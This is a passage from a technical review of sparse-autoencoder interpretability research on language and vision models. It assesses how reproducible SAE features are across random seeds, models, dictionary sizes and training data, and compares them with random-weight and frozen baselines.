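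| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

In these three settings, every pair that passed had both similarities above 0.7. But many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. No pair passed when Li paired trained features at random or matched them to SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random, so a pass is very unlikely to be due to chance.

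A formula shows why 0.7 is too low a threshold for this purpose. Before the rest of the network responds, the relative squared difference between what the two features contribute is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, *ρ* is the similarity of the firing patterns, and *r* is the overall strength of the second feature divided by that of the first. If the features fire identically (*ρ* and *r* are both 1), a direction similarity of 0.7 gives a difference of 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. Even with the most favourable *r*, the product *cρ* must be at least 0.87 to meet the limit. Applying the limit to this formula predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of pairs, so for most purposes the formula can replace the full test and takes less computation.

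The percentages may not carry over to language models. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, going through the DINOv2 data about 80 times, and the SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 used 552 features per patch, which is not very sparse. More generally, a study with a threshold of 0.7 can count features as shared even when removing them has clearly different effects.

### Different language models

An even harder test is whether features return in a different network, since a language model's own training also starts from a random seed. The Arabic script feature of Bricken and colleagues did return. When two models have different numbers of dimensions, as they often do, the cosine similarity between their features' directions is undefined, so researchers have to compare how the features fire instead.

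*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) is an early large comparison of features across models. The researchers ran pairs of language models on the same text and matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose firing correlated with it most. They then dropped matches whose features fired mainly on punctuation or similar tokens, matches whose features had no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and matches in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the matches remained.

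For these pairs, Lan and colleagues tested whether the features are arranged the same way in both models. One of their measures, SVCCA, uses linear transformations to align the two sets of directions and then calculates how well they correlate. Between the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. A second measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave only 0.195, though this was also far above chance.

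These scores measure the similarity of whole spaces, and similar spaces don't have to contain the same features. In the example of the rotated axes, the two runs use the same plane but have no feature in common. SVCCA ignores rotations by design, so it can't show whether two models divide the space in the same way. The selection of pairs also limits the result to features that already fire on similar words. Lan and colleagues show that where two models have corresponding features, the directions of those features are related in similar ways, but they don't show how many features correspond.

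### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

A newer approach trains one dictionary for several models, so the features don't have to be matched afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this for the image models DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 12, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all three. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model converts its activations for an image into feature values, and each model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's own activations from those values.

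Of the 6,144 features, more than 1,000 fired about equally often in all three models. Another large group fired mostly in two of the three. Some fired only in DINOv2, including features for lines that converge in perspective.

Features can fire equally often in different models without firing on the same things. When a feature fired for one model, it fired for both of the others at the same place only 27–34% of the time on average, depending on the model. For the roughly 100 most important features, the figure was 50–80%. Similarly, when training is repeated with other random seeds, the features that matter most to the reconstruction are the most likely to reappear.

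Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23–38% of the features matched at a similarity above 0.5, a lower threshold than the usual 0.7. They take this to mean that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But some of the mismatch may come from the random seed, because two SAEs trained separately on the same model would also differ. Comparing the 23–38% with the match rate between two such SAEs would show how much joint training adds.

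In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a shared dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned stretches of text that end at the same point in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. When the researchers selected active features separately for each model, the strengths of a shared feature correlated across models 1.8 times as highly as those of features from separate SAEs matched after training. Descriptions of the shared features scored about as well as those for separate SAEs, although that comparison included only features with clear descriptions.

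This shows that four quite different models can use one dictionary with little loss. It is weaker evidence that the models had the same features to begin with, because each model in SharedSAE has to help reconstruct the others' activation vectors, which favors features that several models can use. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out the same bias in crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary trained on two models together. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alignment scores may come directly from the training objective, and note that they never trained for shared meaning.

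Another limitation is that all the models read the same text, so even a feature that only detects one word would correlate almost perfectly across models. To test for a shared concept, researchers could give one model an English text and another its Russian translation, then check whether the same feature fires in both.

### Surface cues that return and concepts that don't

The descriptions collected by Gerasimov and colleagues show that features that respond to surface cues often reappear when training is repeated. The word "substring" appears in a larger share of the descriptions of unstable features, but there are many more stable features. Among features with good descriptions, about 740 stable ones and about 400 unstable ones have the word in their description. A feature that detects a string of letters can therefore be as reproducible as one that tracks a concept.

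Every run can also make the same mistake, such as learning a single "sidewalktree" feature from data in which sidewalks and trees always appear together. This is a reason to be cautious about the stability of ReLU SAEs. In Plascencia's synthetic tests, ReLU SAEs recovered almost none of the true features, though these SAEs were much less sparse than the ones trained on GPT-2.

The opposite can also happen, when a concept is present in both runs but the SAEs divide it up differently. Suvorikova and colleagues' method allows for this by letting each feature's activity be spread over several features in the other run, in whatever way keeps the total mismatch small. In their example from a tiny model trained on children's stories, one feature in each of two runs responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned almost 99% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this made up only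 55% of the second feature's activity, so the second apparently covers the first and more. One-to-one matching would only have classified the pair as matched or unmatched.

It is unclear how often such divisions explain a missing feature. Li tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the features in the other SAE. In each setting, 544 to 2,048 pairs had failed the 0.7 threshold, and this worked for at most 11 of them. So in those image models, missing features had seldom just split into several narrower ones.

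Li's test would not detect a rotation, though. In the example with two runs, no fixed weighting of run B's contributions gives run A's first feature at every point. But that feature's strength is always 0.71 times the difference between run B's two strengths. At the point (1, 3), it is 0.71 × (2.83 − 1.41), or about 1. A better test for a missing feature would predict its strength from the strengths of a few features in the other run and check the prediction on new text. If the prediction is accurate, the other SAE has kept the information, even though no single feature represents it.

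## Changing the dictionary size and the training data

Unlike a new random seed, a larger dictionary or a different training text changes an SAE's task, so some features should change too. If features are reusable, though, those the SAE has already found should keep covering the same cases.

### Words that start with "a"

Peng and colleagues give an example of a general feature that loses most of its cases. They ran 200,000 words through Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector, and measured how often certain SAE features fire on words with a given beginning.

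| Dictionary size | Feature | Words in "ab" | Words in "ah" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 0% | 3% | 0% | 78% |

With 512 features, a single feature covers almost every word that starts with "a". With 2,048, narrower features appear for "ab", "ap" and "as", which is called feature splitting. The general feature still exists, but it now fires on only 24–39% of the words in those three groups, which is called feature absorption. It still fires on every word that starts with "ah", apparently because that group has no feature of its own.

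The general feature's specificity stays high while its sensitivity collapses, so reading the texts that activate it would not reveal the problem.

Feature splitting does little harm by itself. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Each feature follows a clear rule, and together they cover the tokens that start with that letter. Absorption is worse because nobody could guess a feature's exceptions from its label.

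### How a narrower feature takes over

Chanin and colleagues traced one such exception in Gemma 2 2B. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word and recorded its activation vector at that word. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, one fired on most words that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the activation vector identified its first letter. A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

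The network did represent the first letter of "short", but the SAE had merged it into that word feature. The feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the word feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing its contribution greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing all of that contribution except the "starts with S" part had no significant effect.

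Chanin and colleagues showed what causes this using toy data built from four features at right angles to each other, one present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE learned one feature for the common feature without the rare one and another for the two together. It still recovered the other two perfectly.

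To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main features. They counted a case as absorption only if one other feature, with a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's, had by far the largest effect on the spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs.

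These rates are probably too low for first letters, because the measure ignores cases where several features represent the letter together or the main feature fires weakly. The rates may not apply to other concepts. The word "short" always starts with "s", so a feature for the word always implies the letter. A concept such as "harmful request" has no fixed list of words, and its features could have many more exceptions or far fewer.

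### Penalising absorption during training

The usual sparsity rules encourage absorption because they count active features one input at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs. For each feature *i*, they find the feature *j* with the most similar decoder direction and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\bigl(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_j \rVert_2\bigr)$$

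to the loss, up to a constant factor. Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative, and $\lVert z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of feature *i*'s squared strengths over the batch.

Suppose a batch has 100 words, 25 of which start with "s", and 5 of those 25 are "short". The directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. An SAE can learn a separate feature for each direction, or its "short" feature can absorb the "starts with S" direction, so that the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short".

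| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of firings | 30 | 25 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 30 | about 27.1 |
| New penalty for this pair | 0 | about 3.8 |

Both versions reconstruct the data perfectly. The absorbed one scores better on the usual measures but worse on the new one, because its two directions overlap.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features, Jin and colleagues found that the penalty reduced both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both but reconstructed worse. Absorption also fell across five random seeds and on two models with about 8 billion parameters. Since the language model stayed the same, at least some of the gaps in general features come from how researchers train SAEs.

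The penalty pushes apart any two features with similar directions, including features for concepts that really overlap, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it could suppress some legitimate features. Neighbouring years on the curve that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama would be a good test case.

### Breaking features into parts

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that even a very large dictionary does not give a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would. The paper supports its argument with two experiments, mainly on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

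One test of completeness adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In the comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features of the larger SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature of the smaller one. Adding such features tended to improve the reconstruction.

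Larger dictionaries add concepts that smaller ones lack, besides dividing up existing ones. For example, one feature in the larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this feature fired, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

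The second experiment tests whether features can be divided. The researchers took the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE and trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild each direction from about 4 of 2,304 "meta-features". Automatic descriptions of these parts were often easy to relate to the original feature:

| Feature | Some of its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E |
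| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R" |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time when given descriptions of the feature's parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, though, because the four wrong options were random features, so a rough overlap such as "something to do with sport" would often be enough to identify the right one.

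The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the feature directions. I estimate roughly that the best 4 of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The features evidently share much structure, but nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, so the listed parts do not fully account for "Einstein".

A feature can have parts and still be reusable. If an "Einstein" feature fires on every mention of Einstein, in any context, it is a good detector of Einstein. The parts matter more for steering, because adding the whole direction could also push the model slightly towards German topics or words that start with "E".

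### The same features at different sizes

The uniqueness and recovery theorems of Peng and colleagues suggest the more optimistic view that common features appear in every good dictionary, whatever its size. To test this, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on the embedding models Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The training data for each was about 90 million texts.

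A feature is called persistent if it has a one-to-one partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. For Gemini, sparse autoencoders of the same size were also trained with a new seed.

| Dictionary size | Number of larger dictionaries | Gemini: returns with a new seed | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
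| 4,096 | 5 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At size 4,096, about 70% of the directions persist in all five larger dictionaries, the highest figure of the three sizes in the table. The other two figures look better when compared with the seed column. At size 32,768, 45.5% of Gemini's features have no match even when only the seed changes, and requiring a match in both larger dictionaries raises that share by only six percentage points. For the smallest dictionary, however, changing the size matters much more than changing the seed.

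The result also holds when features are compared by their firing instead of their directions. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 60% of Gemini's features and 66% of Nemotron's have, in every larger dictionary, a partner whose firing correlates with theirs at 0.7 or more.

Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts, but this doesn't favour the theory over its rivals. Paulo and Belrose also found that common features return more often when only the seed changes, and almost any account in which SAEs learn frequent patterns first would predict the same.

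Large dictionaries also keep many broad features alongside narrow ones. In the largest dictionary for Gemini, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a broader and a narrower feature, including chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". The count doesn't measure how often absorption occurs, because they kept only pairs in which the broad feature fired on at least about 70% of the texts that activated the narrow one.

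### Whether lost general features return

The general feature for "a" returned, as Peng and colleagues had predicted. In the dictionary of 131,072 features, it fired on 93–100% of the words in each of the four groups, and separate features for "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" fired on 75–87% of the words in their own groups.

They also tested 242 word beginnings, 93 continents and countries, and 499 groups of organisms, each set arranged in a hierarchy. At every level of each hierarchy, one of the two largest dictionaries had the closest average match between categories and their best features.

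But Peng and colleagues also allowed more active features in the larger dictionaries, setting *k* to 32 for sizes up to 4,096, to 64 for the next three and to 128 for the two largest. When they trained smaller dictionaries with *k* = 128 as well, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active features. If so, the general feature may have returned because *k* rose rather than because the dictionary grew. Training all nine sizes with *k* = 32 would show whether size alone can bring it back.

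Chanin and colleagues likewise found less absorption in SAEs with more active features, but raising *k* has drawbacks. In their tests, the first-letter features of less sparse SAEs fired on more of the wrong words. Huang and colleagues found that a larger *k* made rare features in GPT-2 more likely to switch off after a harmless rewording.

### Which features are made of which

The meta-SAE experiment breaks the features of a large dictionary into parts that resemble the features of a smaller one. By contrast, Peng and colleagues describe one feature in their dictionary of 4,096 features as a blend of features that are separate in their dictionary of 131,072. The blended feature fires on the word "transform", on the *Transformers* films and on electrical transformers.

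Overlap between directions can't show which ones are basic to the network. If one direction is the sum of two others, each of those two is also the sum minus the other, so any of the three could be the compound. Identifying the basic directions requires other evidence, such as which directions vary independently or have separate effects.

The two results may also differ because of sparsity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the SAEs for GPT-2 all had an average L0 between 35 and 44, although the largest had 128 times as many features as the smallest. According to Peng and colleagues' account, a large dictionary with so few active features would have to contain blends, and "Einstein" could be one. Training meta-SAEs on dictionaries of the same size trained with different values of *k* would test this. If the blends come from a shortage of active features, the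 meta-SAE should explain less of the directions as *k* rises.

There is some evidence for this on Gemini. Among features for words that start with "a", the median cosine similarity between directions was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features (*k* = 64) and 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072 (*k* = 128). This drop would be expected if the shared "a" part had moved into its own feature. Here too, *k* changed along with dictionary size.

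It is unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary language-model SAEs. An embedding model gives one vector for a whole text and is trained to place related texts close together. A token's vector inside a language model also has to help predict the next token, so it carries details of grammar and position that a summary of the text can leave out. Peng and colleagues propose testing token-level vectors next. In the token-level experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, a larger dictionary made features more stable across seeds in one model and much less stable in another.

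### Training on different texts

If features belong to the network, SAEs trained on different texts should share many of them. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five sets of texts: the full collection, the datasets built from Wikipedia, those not built from it, and two random groups of datasets. Depending on the pair of SAEs compared, 26–59% of directions had a match. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% had a match, and usually about 1% did.

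Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because, when the data vary almost equally along two of them, a slight change in the data can rotate both, even if the vectors contain the same concepts as before. A more useful comparison would be a second SAE trained on the same texts with a different seed. Peng and colleagues did this only for other dictionary sizes, and 87% of features reappeared at size 4,096 and 54.5% at size 32,768. If the rate at 16,384 lies somewhere between, the best pairs of datasets come fairly close to that rate, while the worst fall far short. Some pairs also share texts, because the full collection includes the other four datasets.

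How well an SAE captures a particular concept can depend on its training text. In a 2024 experiment, researchers studied the "refusal direction" of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. This direction is the average difference between the model's activation vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers trained one SAE on general web text and another on chat conversations, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. They then tried to reconstruct the refusal direction from as few features as possible. A single feature from the chat SAE reconstructed it better than 32 features from the web SAE.

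The training text mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on chat conversations run through the base version of Qwen reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text run through the chat version. These results come from one small model with one SAE per condition, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed.

Harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a feature for them would do little to reduce an SAE's training loss. Templeton and colleagues estimated that an SAE would need a dictionary of about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Training the SAE on texts in which the concept is common takes much less compute.

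### Text written by the model itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs trained on text unfamiliar to the language model would learn features that the model doesn't really have. In *FaithfulSAE*, they therefore trained SAEs on text that each model had generated itself, starting from only the marker that opens a document. As a check, they trained pairs of TopK SAEs with different seeds and counted the features that each pair shared.

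| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The Pythia models had no instruction training, so the three instruction datasets should be less familiar to them. The larger model's own text gave clearly more stable features, but for the smaller model only FLAN made a noticeable difference. Instruction datasets may also be less varied than free-running text, which could lower stability regardless of familiarity.

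On each of five other models, sparse autoencoders trained on text the model had generated were less stable than those trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. On four of the five, they were also less stable than those trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models learned.

They also counted "fake features", which they define as features that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. Training on the model's own text lowered the share of fake features in five of seven models. Some of these features may not be fake, since a feature that tracks something very common, such as the position in a text, could also fire on random sequences. Because both SAEs in each pair learned from the same text, the seed test can't show whether a feature would appear again in an SAE trained on different text.

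### How much text an SAE needs

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training text but kept its source fixed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with SAEs trained on 500 million. The usual scores barely improved with more data. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the score for automatic descriptions was 0.703 with 5 million vectors and 0.712 with 500 million. Reconstruction was also close to its final level with 25 million, and often with 5 million.

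The features themselves kept changing. The table shows how many had a match in the 500-million SAE under Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, which applies to both the encoder and the decoder.

| Training vectors | BatchTopK: strictly matched | ReLU: strictly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

An SAE can therefore score almost as well as the reference while sharing few of its features. Citing a particular feature as a fact about the model requires more training data than getting good reconstructions does, as well as a check that the feature reappears in other SAEs.

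A looser criterion requires only that the encoder and decoder agree on a feature's partner, and it can pair features that mean different things. In one low-similarity ReLU pair, one feature responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting.

Both features in that pair are at position 2,782 in their dictionaries, and one of the other two pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show also has matching positions. Training doesn't put features in any fixed order, so this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs began with the same weights. If they did, the looser matches may partly reflect that shared start, and there could be fewer strict matches with independent seeds.

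The effect of more data is also hard to separate from the effect of longer training. Ghosh and colleagues state that they trained for the same number of steps on every amount of data and used each vector only once. With a fixed batch of 2,048 vectors, these statements cannot both be true. If the SAEs with less data took fewer steps, some of their features may have been unfinished. In the longer runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, more data made features more stable only up to a point.

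The choice of training vectors matters too. When Ghosh and colleagues picked vectors that were as far apart as possible, instead of at random, description scores rose in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. This selection favoured unusually long vectors, so an SAE can get better description scores by training on a less typical sample of the model's activity.

### Finding a concept and deciding what it means

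Training data can determine which concepts get a feature and what each feature responds to. Only the second effect makes a feature dataset-bound. For example, an SAE trained only on text about forests might have no feature for coral, but its feature for beetles could still work on text about the seaside.

To tell the two apart, researchers can train SAEs on two datasets and run both SAEs on both datasets.

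| Result | What the data decided |
|---|---|
| Only one SAE has a feature for the concept, and that feature works on both datasets | Which concepts the SAE found |
| Both SAEs have the feature, and the two fire on the same texts in both datasets | Neither, for this concept |
| A feature tracks the concept in its own dataset but not in the other | What the feature means |

The refusal experiment looks like the first case. The web SAE had no compact way to represent refusal, but nothing suggests that the chat SAE's feature has a different meaning outside chat. Reconstruction alone can't confirm that the meaning stays the same, since it doesn't show when the feature fires on other text.

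Peng and colleagues ran part of this comparison. They found that 22–61% of features had a partner in the other SAE with a firing correlation of at least 0.7, depending on the pair of datasets and which one was used for testing. The rest could belong to the first or third case, or could be features that change with the seed. Features that were common in both datasets were much more likely to have a partner with a similar direction, which suggests that many of the others lacked one because one dataset rarely contained their concept. But rare features are also less stable across seeds, so frequency can't distinguish between these explanations.

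Absorption may be a mild form of the third case. A "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short" when the dictionary has a separate feature for that word, and whether the dictionary has one probably depends on how often the word appears in the training text. If so, the same general feature would have different exceptions in SAEs trained on legal documents and on children's stories. To test this, one could remove every passage containing "short" from an SAE's training text, train the SAE on the same language model, and check whether its "starts with S" feature fires on the word. If it does, that would be evidence that the exception came from the training text.

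## Comparison with random baselines

To interpret a high description score, such as 0.9, we need to know what an SAE would score if there were nothing to find. A null test measures this by running the same procedure on a system with some of its learned parts replaced by random numbers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the activation vectors of a BERT model with random weights predicts better than chance whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The title refers to a similar null test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it checked so many locations that some matched by chance.

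A score is evidence for learned concepts only if it is more likely when those concepts are present than when they are absent. Suppose 90% of SAEs that have found real concepts score above 0.85, and so do 85% of SAEs that have found none. Such a score then multiplies the odds of real concepts by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. But a trained and a random system with the same score may still differ in ways the score doesn't measure. The meaning of a tie also depends on which part of the system is random.

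| What is random | What is still learned | What a tie suggests about the score |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's weights | The SAE | It reflects the text or the architecture, not what the language model learned |
| Part of the SAE | The language model and the rest of the SAE | It doesn't depend on learning that part |
| The whole dictionary | The language model | It reflects the language model's vectors, not the SAE's training |

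### SAEs on language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions, with 32 active per token. They compared the ordinary trained models with four variants:

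- All weights are random, but each weight matrix keeps the mean and variance it had in the trained model.
- The same, except that the model keeps its trained input embeddings.
- The model is at step 0, before any training.
- As a control, the model keeps its trained weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random input vector.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random weights. In the smallest model, description scores were noticeably lower for random weights.

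The description score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia 1B, SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features reconstructed activations much worse than the standard ones, but their descriptions scored about as well.

### How text alone can produce features

The features that Heap and colleagues show from random models mostly detect a single token. One fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. Another fired on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

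A model can support single-token features without any training. Each occurrence of "Stark" starts with the same input vector. The random layers add to that vector without erasing it, so the occurrences still have similar vectors in later layers. Text is also already sparse, since each position holds one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In a control that removes only the link between a token and its vector, the interpretable features disappear.

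Multiplication by random weights preserves this kind of structure. If an input is a sparse sum of directions plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, then

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ stays the same, so an SAE could still find it. Random networks may also create sparse-looking structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer or weaker features than they needed for the original vectors. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more.

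A dictionary full of word detectors can therefore have a high description score, but that doesn't show that a trained model's dictionary is full of them.

### What separates trained from random models

To measure how strongly a feature depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues looked at its strongest examples and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy is 0 if the feature fires on only one token, and about 2.3 if its activation is spread evenly over ten. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

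High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is a concept, because the control's features had high entropy but made no sense. But in the largest Pythia model, only the version with trained weights and normal inputs had features with both high entropy and good descriptions. In the random versions, features that fired on more tokens generally had worse descriptions. Features that score well on both measures are the best candidates for reusable concepts, and counting them would be more informative than comparing average scores.

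Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control on their one-layer model in 2023. When the weights were random, they found many single-token features, such as one for "nature", and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code. They could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training gives activation vectors a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

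Researchers who replied to Heap and colleagues in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* mostly attributed the result to the scoring method. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, since "fires on this token" predicts their activation well. Another was not surprised by the result, having expected SAEs to learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that average description scores don't show it.

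Other comparisons do show a clear difference. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier chess study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the input the way a word is. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for interpretable raw dimensions, without an SAE. With random weights, none of the 175 features tested per model reached the cutoff score in two of the models, and 11 did in the third.

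### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that make features fire are random. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
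- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. For interpretation, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features per SAE and scored the descriptions by detection. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87–0.88 for the soft-frozen one, against 0.5 for guessing.

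Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from one or five selected features. Causal editing swaps feature values between inputs, for example to change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its output for the language spoken there as French. Its score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
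|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by comparing a baseline score with the trained SAE's score on each task. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretation and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and the frozen decoder scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, because the soft-frozen decoder is well behind on probing, especially with five features, and the frozen decoder is well behind on editing. The frozen decoder's directions were also not pure noise, since the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activation vectors. With uniformly random directions, its probing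 score was 0.67.

In layer 19, the gap in single-feature probing was larger, with the trained BatchTopK SAE scoring 0.81 and the best baseline 0.76. Across all layers and models tested, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are equally good.

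Another reason some ties in editing are uninformative is that the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing. Such an edit should score about 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the others, or 0.5 on average. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 in layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, so a baseline could match them with hardly any success at editing. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.72, the frozen encoder 0.64 and the frozen decoder 0.55.

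The probing test is also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it several times on the same SAE and estimated that two single-feature scores, each from one run, must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise. On synthetic data, SAEs that recovered the true features better also tended to score higher, so the test still measures something real. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 can detect differences of about 0.004. Running the frozen baselines on it would measure the gap more precisely.

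### What the frozen baselines can still learn

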